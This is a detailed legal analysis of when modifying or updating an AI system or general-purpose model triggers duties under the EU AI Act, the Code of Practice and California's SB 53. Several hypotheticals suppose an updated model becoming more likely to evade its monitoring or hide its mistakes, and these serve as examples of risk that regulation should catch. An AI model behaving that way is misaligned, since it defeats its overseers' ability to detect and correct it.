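In the last variant, the assistant's developer turns it into an agent, a system that can plan and use software with little supervision, and a company connects it to internal systems. If a manager then asks it to fill a vacant post by the end of the month, it might open the folder of applications, rank the candidates and email rejections, although nobody chose to use AI for recruitment.

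Article 25(1)(c) applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose, and in this case it is hard to say who did. The developer added the abilities, the company gave the agent access to the applications, and the manager made an ordinary request. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to purposes that emerge from a system's own behaviour. The European Commission thinks the Act's existing definitions cover agents, but describes its thinking on them as preliminary. Until there is guidance, a company can reduce its legal risk by denying the agent access to applicant records.

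### Four linked systems in a hospital

Article 25 looks for one company that changed one system. CERRE's example of linked hospital systems, mentioned earlier, shows how a risk can arise when no company has done anything that the article covers. There are four high-risk systems from different vendors, each with its own conformity assessment:

| System | What it does | What it takes from another system |
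|---|---|---|
| Surgical risk | Estimates the risk of major complications and of death within 30 days | Nothing |
| Anaesthesia | Suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation | The surgical risk rating, so that it treats high-risk patients more cautiously |
| Ward monitoring | Raises an alarm when a patient's vital signs worsen | The surgical risk class, which sets how sensitive the alarm is |
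| Beds and discharge | Helps allocate intensive-care and ward beds and decide on discharge | The ward system's estimate of the chance of deterioration |

The surgical risk vendor then makes its planned recalibration, which improves accuracy for elderly patients.

In a hypothetical case, the old version puts a 78-year-old woman in the high-risk class and the new one puts her in the low-risk class. The new estimate may well be better. But the ward system uses looser alarm limits for low-risk patients, to avoid false alarms, and its vendor validated those limits on patients the old version classed as low-risk. Few of them were her age. If her condition worsens in a way that was rare in that group, the alarm may come late. The bed system would also receive the low-risk estimate and might suggest moving her out of intensive care.

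None of the vendors' tests would catch this. The surgical risk vendor sees an improvement, and its update is probably not a substantial modification. The other three vendors changed nothing, so they have no reason to test again. The hospital hasn't rebranded or repurposed any of the systems.

CERRE leaves open who should be responsible but points to two relevant parts of the Act. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release, which might reveal the late alarms, but only after they happened. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a system or component used in it. That agreement could oblige the surgical risk vendor to warn the ward vendor before each recalibration. But the two systems exchange data through the hospital's own information system, so the vendors may have no contract with each other.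 The hospital is probably in the best position to find the problem, for example by running both versions of the risk score side by side for a few weeks and comparing the alarms each would produce.

### What the original provider must hand over

A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 has to assess a product that it did not build. Article 25(2) therefore requires the original provider to cooperate closely with it and to supply the information, technical access and other help that it needs. CERRE, writing in June 2026, criticised the vagueness of this duty. The amendment adopted the next month lists three things that the duty includes where they are relevant:

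- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

For a hiring tool, this might mean the vendor's accuracy results for each age group, a warning that the tool handles career gaps badly, and a test account. The list doesn't define how much access is enough, and the article still protects trade secrets.

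The original provider can avoid the Article 25(2) duty to help the new provider by clearly specifying that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". A company that ignores this restriction and builds a hiring tool still becomes the provider and owes all of a provider's duties, but it has no right to that help. The wording suits the developer of a general assistant but makes little sense for a vendor whose product is already high-risk, so such a vendor probably can't use it to refuse help after a substantial modification.

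CERRE points out that the Act doesn't say where the restriction must appear for the exclusion to apply, or whether the developer must also back it with technical safeguards. CERRE also finds it unclear how the exclusion fits with Article 25(4), whose duty to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system has no matching opt-out. A developer could therefore forbid hiring uses and still have to cooperate with a firm whose hiring tool includes its system.

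The July amendment didn't resolve this conflict, but it did name AI models among the things Article 25(4) covers. A firm that builds a hiring tool on a licensed model can now argue more easily that the model's developer must sign an agreement. The developer would reply that the firm is breaking the licence. If the licence permits the firm's use, the agreement is a natural place to require the developer to give notice before it changes model versions.

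Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components from its written agreement requirement, but not general-purpose models released the same way. Read literally, it requires a developer that posts such a model for anyone to download to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, including companies the developer has never heard of. The AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which could make this easier.

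Original providers may not know that someone has modified their system. CERRE finds that the modifier has no direct duty to tell them, although it must register its high-risk system in the EU database. A developer with thousands of customers who use its model through an API (an interface that lets software use a model remotely) can see little of what they build. CERRE's companion paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), adds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

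### The one-third rule for models

According to Recital 97 of the Act, companies can modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act doesn't specify when a company that does this becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a *downstream modifier* (a company that changes a model first supplied by someone else) becomes the provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission counts the modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

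The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold for when modifying a model makes a company its provider. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that many European businesses modify existing models and that a small modification should not unduly burden them. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

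A typical fine-tuning job falls far below the threshold. For many large language models, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so total compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

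If the original training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^24, nearly 5,000 times what the company used. The company would have to train the model on about 4.8 trillion tokens to reach it.

A modifier can also estimate its compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed used. In one example, the Commission assumes an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At that rate, the fine-tuning job takes about 240 hours of chip time, and reaching the threshold takes about 1.1 million hours. Either method is acceptable if the provider judges its estimate accurate to within 30%.

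Developers often keep their training compute secret. A modifier that can't be expected to know the figure, and can't estimate it, uses a fallback. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission generally presumes that a model able to generate language, images or video is general-purpose. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, the results would be:

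| What the modifier knows about the original | Threshold (FLOP) | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 | 4.8 trillion |
| Compute unknown, not a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |

The fallbacks are based on the lowest figure in each tier, so a modifier rarely gains by not knowing the true figure. In this example, using the fallback lowers the threshold by a factor of 60, but the fine-tuning job is still about 80 times too small to reach it.

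The Commission says it chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. When a company retrains all of a model's parameters, it in effect crosses the threshold if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

The guidelines contain no rule for adding up successive modifications. If a company fine-tunes a model every month, or buys one that another firm has already modified, it is unclear which compute to add together and which model counts as the original. It can also be unclear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's API, the developer usually keeps the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the developer modified the model.

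### How firm is the rule?

The guidelines call the one-third rule "an indicative criterion", so a modification below the threshold could still make a company a provider if it significantly changed what the model can do or the risks it poses. The *General FAQ* presents the threshold as if it were the whole test. Neither document is binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

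In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post by compliance professionals, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) object that a test based on compute may miss changes that need little compute but greatly alter a model's risks. They cite the academics Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who treat a modification as substantial if it involves fine-tuning, distillation, changes to the model's core architecture or the removal of safeguards by altering parameters. On that view, far more companies would become model providers than under the Commission's rule.

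Endal and colleagues describe a cautious approach, in which a company documents every adaptation as if it might be a provider, and a pragmatic one, in which it does so only for adaptations that cross the threshold or clearly change the model's behaviour, generality or risk. The cautious approach takes little extra work for an ordinary fine-tuning job, because a competent engineering team will already have records of the data and settings it used.

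The rule doesn't seem to have changed in 2026. In May, the official publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered the version of 18 July 2025. In an April 2026 copy of its online answers, the Commission repeats the one-third threshold and both fallbacks, and says the approach may change as technology and the market evolve. The July amendment didn't write the rule into Article 25. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough.

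### What a modifier owes above the threshold

Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to its own modification. The European Commission applies this to each of the four duties in Article 53(1):

- The technical documentation for authorities covers the modification, including new sources of training data.
- The information for companies that build the model into their systems has the same limit.
- The copyright policy covers the data used in the modification.
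- The public summary of training content also covers only that data.

A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If it releases the new model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, it has to provide only the copyright policy and the public summary, unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

These limits also ease a timing problem that Endal and colleagues raise. A developer that put its model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while a company that modifies the model in December 2026 may have to comply immediately. The modifier can at least document its own work without waiting for the original developer's files.

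The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. A modifier that crosses the threshold becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model and must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. It does not limit these extra duties to the modification, and it is hard to see how it could, since a modification's dangerous capabilities can't be tested separately from the model.

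Few companies could exceed this threshold by accident. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to train a systemic-risk model from scratch.

The one-third rule alone can leave nobody responsible for the extra duties on systemic-risk models when the original model is just below that tier. Suppose the original model took 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a modifier adds 1 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. But the modification used only about a tenth of the original compute, so the modifier is not a provider under the one-third rule, and the original developer's own model is still below 10^25. The Commission could still apply its broader test and argue that the modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk.

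### Models that a company modifies for its own use

A company may make a large modification and never offer the result to anyone else. As CERRE reads Recital 97, a model used purely for internal processes brings no duties for its provider if the company could still supply its products and services to others without those processes, people's rights are unaffected, and the model is not in the systemic-risk tier.

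Each condition leaves room for dispute. CERRE gives the example of a model in a back-office function that gradually comes to support a service for customers. An insurer might modify a model to summarise internal meeting notes, then let its claims staff use it on customers' files, and eventually be unable to process claims without it. The insurer would not have supplied the model to anyone, but it would probably have lost the exemption at some point. Employees have rights too, so a model that helps decide on promotions or dismissals is unlikely to qualify even if no customer encounters it.

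The European Commission says that internal use counts as placing a model on the market "at least" if it is essential to a product or service for third parties or affects people's rights in the EU. Other internal uses might also count. For now, this uncertainty matters mainly to companies with very large training budgets, because a modifier below the one-third threshold is usually not a model provider.

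### Will companies choose prompts to stay below the line?

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect some companies to avoid compliance costs by arranging their work so that it meets the letter of the Act but defeats its purpose. They cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. They predict, for example, that deployers of high-risk systems will adapt them with prompts instead of fine-tuning. A deployer can then argue that it has barely changed the system, and so made no substantial modification, even if the effect is the same as fine-tuning.

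This is weak as a legal argument, because the definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on technique. If a retailer instructs its hiring tool to prefer candidates without career gaps, the new prompt could affect the tool's compliance as much as retraining would. The prediction is more plausible for enforcement, since an authority may never learn that someone rewrote a prompt.

Choosing between a prompt and fine-tuning rarely affects a company's model duties. A prompt uses no training compute, and under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose, it isn't part of the model. The fine-tuning job in the example above was also thousands of times too small to trigger model duties, so using a prompt instead would have made no difference to them.

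Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet of companies choosing techniques for this reason. Endal and colleagues describe two firms that adapted other companies' models without training them. One sells a platform of chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other, the Swiss company Unique AI, sells agents to banks and insurers. Both relied on prompts and on retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Both excluded high-risk uses and concluded that they were not model providers, which looks right. But prompting and retrieval are also cheap and common, so these cases don't show that the Act influenced the firms' choice.

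On legal advice, Unique AI regards itself as a distributor rather than a provider in most of its deployments. That is a more generous reading, because a company that builds a system from other firms' models and sells it under its own name would normally be the *system's* provider.

Yew and colleagues also predict that providers will define their products' intended uses narrowly, so that customers who go beyond those uses become responsible. Article 25 gives providers an incentive to do this, because a developer that rules out high-risk uses can also refuse to help anyone who ignores the restriction. The Commission's draft classification guidelines would limit this tactic, because a developer that promotes hiring uses in its marketing could itself be the provider of a high-risk system, even if its contract forbids those uses.

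Distillation may be a more effective way to avoid the model rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that trains a new model on another model's outputs doesn't have to count the compute used to train the other model. If it trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of such output, it uses about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than half the level at which the Commission generally presumes that a model is general-purpose. The company would probably owe no model duties unless its small model could competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is often the purpose of distilling a strong general model.

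## What must a developer do in the EU when it updates its own general-purpose model?

A developer that retrains its own general-purpose model does not have to check whether it has become the provider of a new one, unlike a company that retrains another developer's model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a general-purpose model as the same model from the start of its large pretraining run. Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, is part of that model's lifecycle, whether before or after release.

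If a developer pretrains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the result still counts as the same model. If an outside company did the same reinforcement learning, it would become the provider of a new model, because its compute would be double the one-third threshold.

The Commission first considered a stricter approach in its draft guidelines, under which a provider's own modifications, including fine-tuning, could create a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The final version explains that the Commission reads "model" broadly because developers distil models, merge the weights of several, and store weights at lower precision to make them cheaper to run, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

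Product names don't determine whether a model is new either. Version 4.1 of a chatbot's model is the same model as version 4 if it builds on version 4's pretraining, while version 5 is a new model if it comes from a fresh pretraining run, even if users barely notice a difference. A small model distilled from a large one is harder to classify. It may have had its own pretraining run, which suggests a new model, but the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary.

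### An update extends the existing duties

An updated model is still the same model, so the provider's duties continue to apply. Under the guidelines, the provider must keep its technical documentation current throughout the model's lifecycle, along with the information it gives companies that build on the model. Its copyright policy applies to any new training data. The AI Office's template for the public summary of training content specifies when the provider must revise that summary. For a systemic-risk model, the provider must also assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions.

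Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies that deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A developer that releases a heavily retrained version of a June 2025 model in December 2026 can therefore keep the 2027 deadline, while a competitor with a weaker model pretrained this year must comply now. This gives developers a reason to keep building on old pretraining runs, though few are likely to delay a better model just to get a few more months to comply.

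### When further training takes a model past 10^25 FLOP

An update can move a model into the systemic-risk tier, because the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to cumulative training compute. The provider must then notify the Commission promptly, and no later than two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or it becomes clear that it will, whichever comes first.

Suppose a developer has used 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP on a model. On 1 March it approves an update that will take another 1 × 10^24, for a total of 1.02 × 10^25. The developer then knows that the model will pass the threshold, so it should notify the Commission by 15 March, even if the training run doesn't reach it until May.

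The developer must count compute beyond what the final training runs use. If it generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. By the same logic, it probably must also count the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It doesn't have to count the compute used for evaluations or for training a separate reward model that scores those attempts.

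The Commission's guidelines tell providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle, which suggests that training after the first release counts toward the model's training compute. A developer might argue that it doesn't, because Recital 111 of the Act refers to activities that enhance a model "prior to deployment". But each updated version is also trained before its own deployment.

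The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Such a developer would be wise to contact the AI Office before its next update. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the tier, for instance because its benchmark scores are well below those of the most advanced models. It can't use its safeguards to support this argument, and its duties continue while the Commission considers it. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, which could happen if an update raises those benchmark scores.

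Once a model is in the tier, further training doesn't seem to require another notification, because it is still the same model. A new pretraining run above the threshold does require one.

More developers may face this step as compute grows. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

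### When a Model Report goes out of date

The Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing risk but does not specify how. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the steps for developers that sign it. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment and give the AI Office a Model Report before they put a systemic-risk model on the market.

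The most important part of the report is a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. The report describes the model's versions, includes the system prompt, and outlines the developer's plans for the model over the next six months, which gives the AI Office some warning of coming updates. However, an update in the outline is not exempt from a new assessment, unlike a pre-determined change to a high-risk system.

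Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its argument. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) or affordances (such as its access to tools) have changed materially, or will.
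- People use the model differently, or developers have built it into different systems, to a material extent.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, such as a much better testing method.

Several of these can happen without any new training. Suppose a developer argues that its model can't carry out a long cyberattack on its own because it loses track of its work after two hours. If the developer then gives it a tool for storing and retrieving notes, the argument may no longer hold, even though the weights are the same. Giving the model more computing power for each answer, which the Code names as an example, could have a similar effect. The argument could also fail because of an incident with a competitor's model.

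If the developer made the change deliberately and offers it on the market, it must finish the full assessment and the updated report before release. In other cases, such as an incident, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of the problem.

In the full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It can reuse earlier work that still applies. The updated report must include a changelog, and the signatory must give the AI Office access to it within five business days after its own approval process has confirmed the update. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it supplies an interim version without delay.

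The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, which is slow by the standards of software releases. A developer that wants to ship an improvement next week therefore has a strong incentive to conclude that the change isn't material, and the Code doesn't set a numerical threshold for "material".

### The six-monthly update

For models that are among its most capable on the market, a signatory must also provide an updated Model Report, based on another full assessment, at least every six months.

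Suppose a developer releases an update every month, and each one raises the model's score on a cyberattack benchmark by two points. The developer might reasonably decide that no single update is material. A new report is still due after six months, by which time the score has risen by 12 points. The rules for high-risk systems set no such deadline, although CERRE suggested periodic reviews for them.

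The Code doesn't require a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the signatory has identified.

The exception for an unchanged model doesn't include the word "materially", so read literally, even the small monthly updates in the example would rule it out. The exception for an imminent release could lead to late reports, because a developer could expect to launch a successor within a month and then postpone the launch. The developer would then have no basis for continuing to withhold the report, but the AI Office might have to ask for it.

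### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code relaxes some requirements for a model that is no more dangerous than one the developer has already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's large, medium and small models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it can use the work on Opus to support the release of Sonnet.

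The comparison starts from a *safe reference model*, which must have completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and whose Model Report the AI Office must have. A model already on the market when the Commission published the chapter in July 2025 can also be the reference, even without such an assessment. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

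The other model must then meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

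The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk. An update might make a model much better at chemistry but no more persuasive, so it could qualify with respect to manipulation but not chemical weapons. The Code treats each version as a separate model for these comparisons, so a developer can compare an update with an earlier version of the same model.

A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluators for the risk in question. The developer can also skip the six-monthly update if the model qualifies for every identified risk. The developer must still submit a Model Report justifying why the model meets the conditions.

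Developers usually update a model to make it more capable, so the lighter rules will suit a cheaper or smaller version better than a typical upgrade. The rules also depend heavily on the benchmarks, and an update could make the model more likely to hide its mistakes without changing any score. That change would matter under the third condition, but only if the developer looked for it.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time to keep a model on the market after the main evidence for its safety no longer holds, but the general duty to update the Model Report could require action sooner.

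### Checks between full assessments

Signatories must also run lighter evaluations throughout the model's lifecycle, at *trigger points* that they choose and justify in their safety framework. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, a new group of users or a new tool. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards. Poor results can lead to a broader or a full assessment.

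These checks help a developer decide whether a change is material. If it runs the same short set of tests on every version, it will notice a jump in dangerous capability that it might miss by testing only the updates it already considers important.

### How OpenAI applies the rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is a public summary of how the company intends to comply with the Code, and also serves as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. Its wording is looser than the Code's in several places. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that shows how a developer could turn the Code into more specific commitments. METR, which evaluates AI models, hasn't signed the Code and doesn't present the template as its own recommendation.

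| | Code of Practice | OpenAI | METR's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model that call for a new report or full assessment | Material changes in capabilities, propensities or affordances | Material changes in capabilities through further post-training, as an example | Material changes in capabilities, propensities, configurations or affordances |
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Provide an updated report | Decide whether to update the report | Repeat the full assessment |
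| When "no change" removes the six-monthly duty | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not *materially* changed | Same as the Code |
| Trigger points for lighter evaluations | Chosen and justified by the developer | Release of an updated model, or reason to believe its risk profile may have materially changed | Each doubling of effective compute, each post-training phase, new tools, wider access for staff, and others |

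(Post-training is the training that follows pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in method.)

OpenAI gives two further examples of when it would update a Model Report: a serious incident, and a use or integration into its own systems that materially increases risk. The Code's versions are broader and include near misses, incidents with similar models, and any material change in how people use the model, whether or not the developer thinks the risk has increased. OpenAI's other two grounds for not updating follow the Code closely: a more capable model due in less than a month, and a "similarly safe or safer" model.

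The Code and OpenAI's wording differ most on propensities. If six months of updates left a model's abilities roughly unchanged but made it more likely to work around its monitoring, the Code would require a six-monthly update because a propensity had changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could decide that no such update was necessary because capabilities hadn't materially changed.

OpenAI may apply stricter rules internally, since the document is only a summary and its examples aren't a complete list. The AI Office will judge a signatory against the Code, so a narrower summary doesn't reduce what OpenAI has to do. But outsiders can't see the full framework, so they can hold the company only to the summary's wording.

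OpenAI's trigger points are also less firm. The company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, while the Code requires signatories to run them at appropriate points throughout the model's lifecycle. METR's template commits the developer to testing the model before it gets new tools and before it runs significant internal operations, since both can change the risk even when the public gets no new version.

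### Developers that did not sign

The Code is voluntary, and PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign it. The Act still binds a developer that does not sign. If the developer has a systemic-risk model, it must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's lifecycle and keep its documentation current. It has no six-monthly deadline and no automatic right to use the Code's exceptions.

A developer that hasn't signed the Code must convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. The European Commission expects it to report those methods and explain how they ensure compliance, for example by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one. The developer could commit to reassessing its model after every update above a certain size instead of every six months. This ought to be acceptable if it catches risky changes at least as reliably as the six-month schedule. The Commission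 also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models throughout the lifecycle.

### Testing unreleased versions on live users

Developers often test a new version of a model before they announce it. In an A/B test, some of a chatbot's users get the new version and the rest keep the old one. In a private preview, selected customers get early access. Developers also put unreleased models on public comparison sites, where visitors send the same prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer.

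Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research and testing before release, but not real-world tests. Article 60 sets rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems. The Act has no equivalent for general-purpose models, so it is unclear when testing one in real-world conditions counts as placing it on the market.

A developer can argue that these tests are research, because it is collecting data to decide whether to release the version, hasn't offered it for sale, and may withdraw it the next day. If the test runs on a comparison site, the developer can also argue that it isn't a provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark" and visitors to the site see neither.

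The opposite reading relies on the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Someone who gets the test version in a commercial chatbot is using it, perhaps for real work. The Commission's examples of market placement include the first time a provider offers a model through an API or in a chatbot on a website, and none of them requires a minimum number of users.

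The second reading seems stronger for A/B tests and for previews that customers use for their ordinary work. The research argument is more convincing when a developer gives access only to specialists whose job is to find faults. Comparison sites are harder to classify because visitors know they are testing models but can use the answers however they like.

The lifecycle view further weakens the research argument when a developer updates a model. The exemption applies to models that have not yet reached the market, so it may not cover a new version of a model that is already there. A signatory then has to determine whether an A/B test makes the change, rather than the model, available on the market. If it does and the change is material, the signatory must finish the full assessment before the test starts.

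The Code lists staged access as a way to reduce risk, but not as a substitute for the assessment. Staged access can include widening access as monitoring results come in. Even a test on 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users would reach a million people.

A cautious developer can finish the assessment before the test or leave EU users out of the test until the assessment is finished. Outsiders would find it hard to check which option it chose. The Commission itself declined in September to say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

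### Enforcement since August 2026

During the first year of the general-purpose rules, the AI Office treated signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission said this leniency would end on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has since been able to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

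The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could require providers to reduce risks. In extreme cases, he said, it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

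*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The September statement also concerned incidents, and neither it nor the November questions appear to have addressed how large an update must be before a developer must revise its Model Report.

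## When is a frontier model "substantially modified" under California's SB 53?

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The same section requires each large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each large developer writes its own test. Smaller frontier developers don't have to write one.

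### What the report contains

Every frontier developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

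Developers commonly launch a model with a *system card* or *model card*, which describes the model's abilities and test results. A card that includes the required information counts as the transparency report.

SB 53 has no shorter form of report for a modified model. A developer that publishes a short addendum on what changed must still cover every required item, and it is unclear whether the addendum and the original model card can together count as one report. It is safer to reissue the whole card with a new release date and current risk results.

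A developer may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Section 22757.12 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. That rule could matter when a developer decides that an update isn't substantial, because the old report stays on its website. If that report says the model couldn't help a novice carry out a certain attack, but the updated model can, readers will get the wrong idea of the version now in use. The developer would reply that the statement was about the earlier version. A version number and date beside each risk claim would prevent much of this dispute.

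### Clues in the wording

The statute's definition of a frontier model narrows the question a little. As Counsel Stack reproduces it, the definition counts the compute from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Under that wording, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are kinds of *material* modification, whereas the reporting duty applies to a *substantially* modified model. Courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things, so a developer has a decent argument that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require a new report.

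The rule on frameworks requires developers to explain how they determine when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This also implies that the amount of change matters and that developers have some freedom to set the threshold.

A developer could sensibly treat a model as substantially modified, and publish a new report, whenever an update makes a required part of the last report materially inaccurate. If every required statement is still accurate after the update, the public would learn little from a new report except the new release date.

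Under this rule, an update that makes a chatbot less flattering would usually not need a new report. If an update raises a model's success rate on cyberattack tasks from 20% to 45%, a large developer would need a new report because its reports must summarise such results, but a smaller developer would not because its reports contain no risk results. Both would need a new report if they added video output to a text-only model. This rule is only one possible reading of the law, but it is easier to apply than a general impression of how much a model has changed.

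Whether a heavily retrained model is "new" or "modified" makes little difference in California, since both need the same report. It is harder to decide whether a smaller update counts as a substantial modification.

### Which releases count as deployment

A developer deploys a model when it gives a third party access to it, whether to use, change or copy the model or to combine it with other software. This includes offering the model through a chatbot or an API, or as downloadable weights. The definition has no minimum number of users, so a preview for ten corporate customers who use the model in their daily work is a deployment.

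The exception covers access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. A developer doesn't have to publish a report before giving an updated version to outside specialists who look for faults. It can probably also put an unreleased version on a public comparison site, where visitors come to judge models, without publishing a report first. EU law has no equivalent exception for general-purpose models and is less clear on this point.

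A/B tests in a commercial chatbot are harder to classify because the definition doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The developer may run the test mainly to compare two versions, while users who get the new one want help with their work. If the test runs for months and reaches a large share of users, it is hard to believe that its primary purpose is evaluation.

A model that only the developer's own staff use isn't deployed, however much the developer has changed it. A large frontier developer must still send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies in writing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says developers have "significant discretion" over what these reports contain. If an update made an internal coding agent more likely to evade its monitoring, the public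 might not find out until the company released the model.

### Fine-tuning that crosses the threshold

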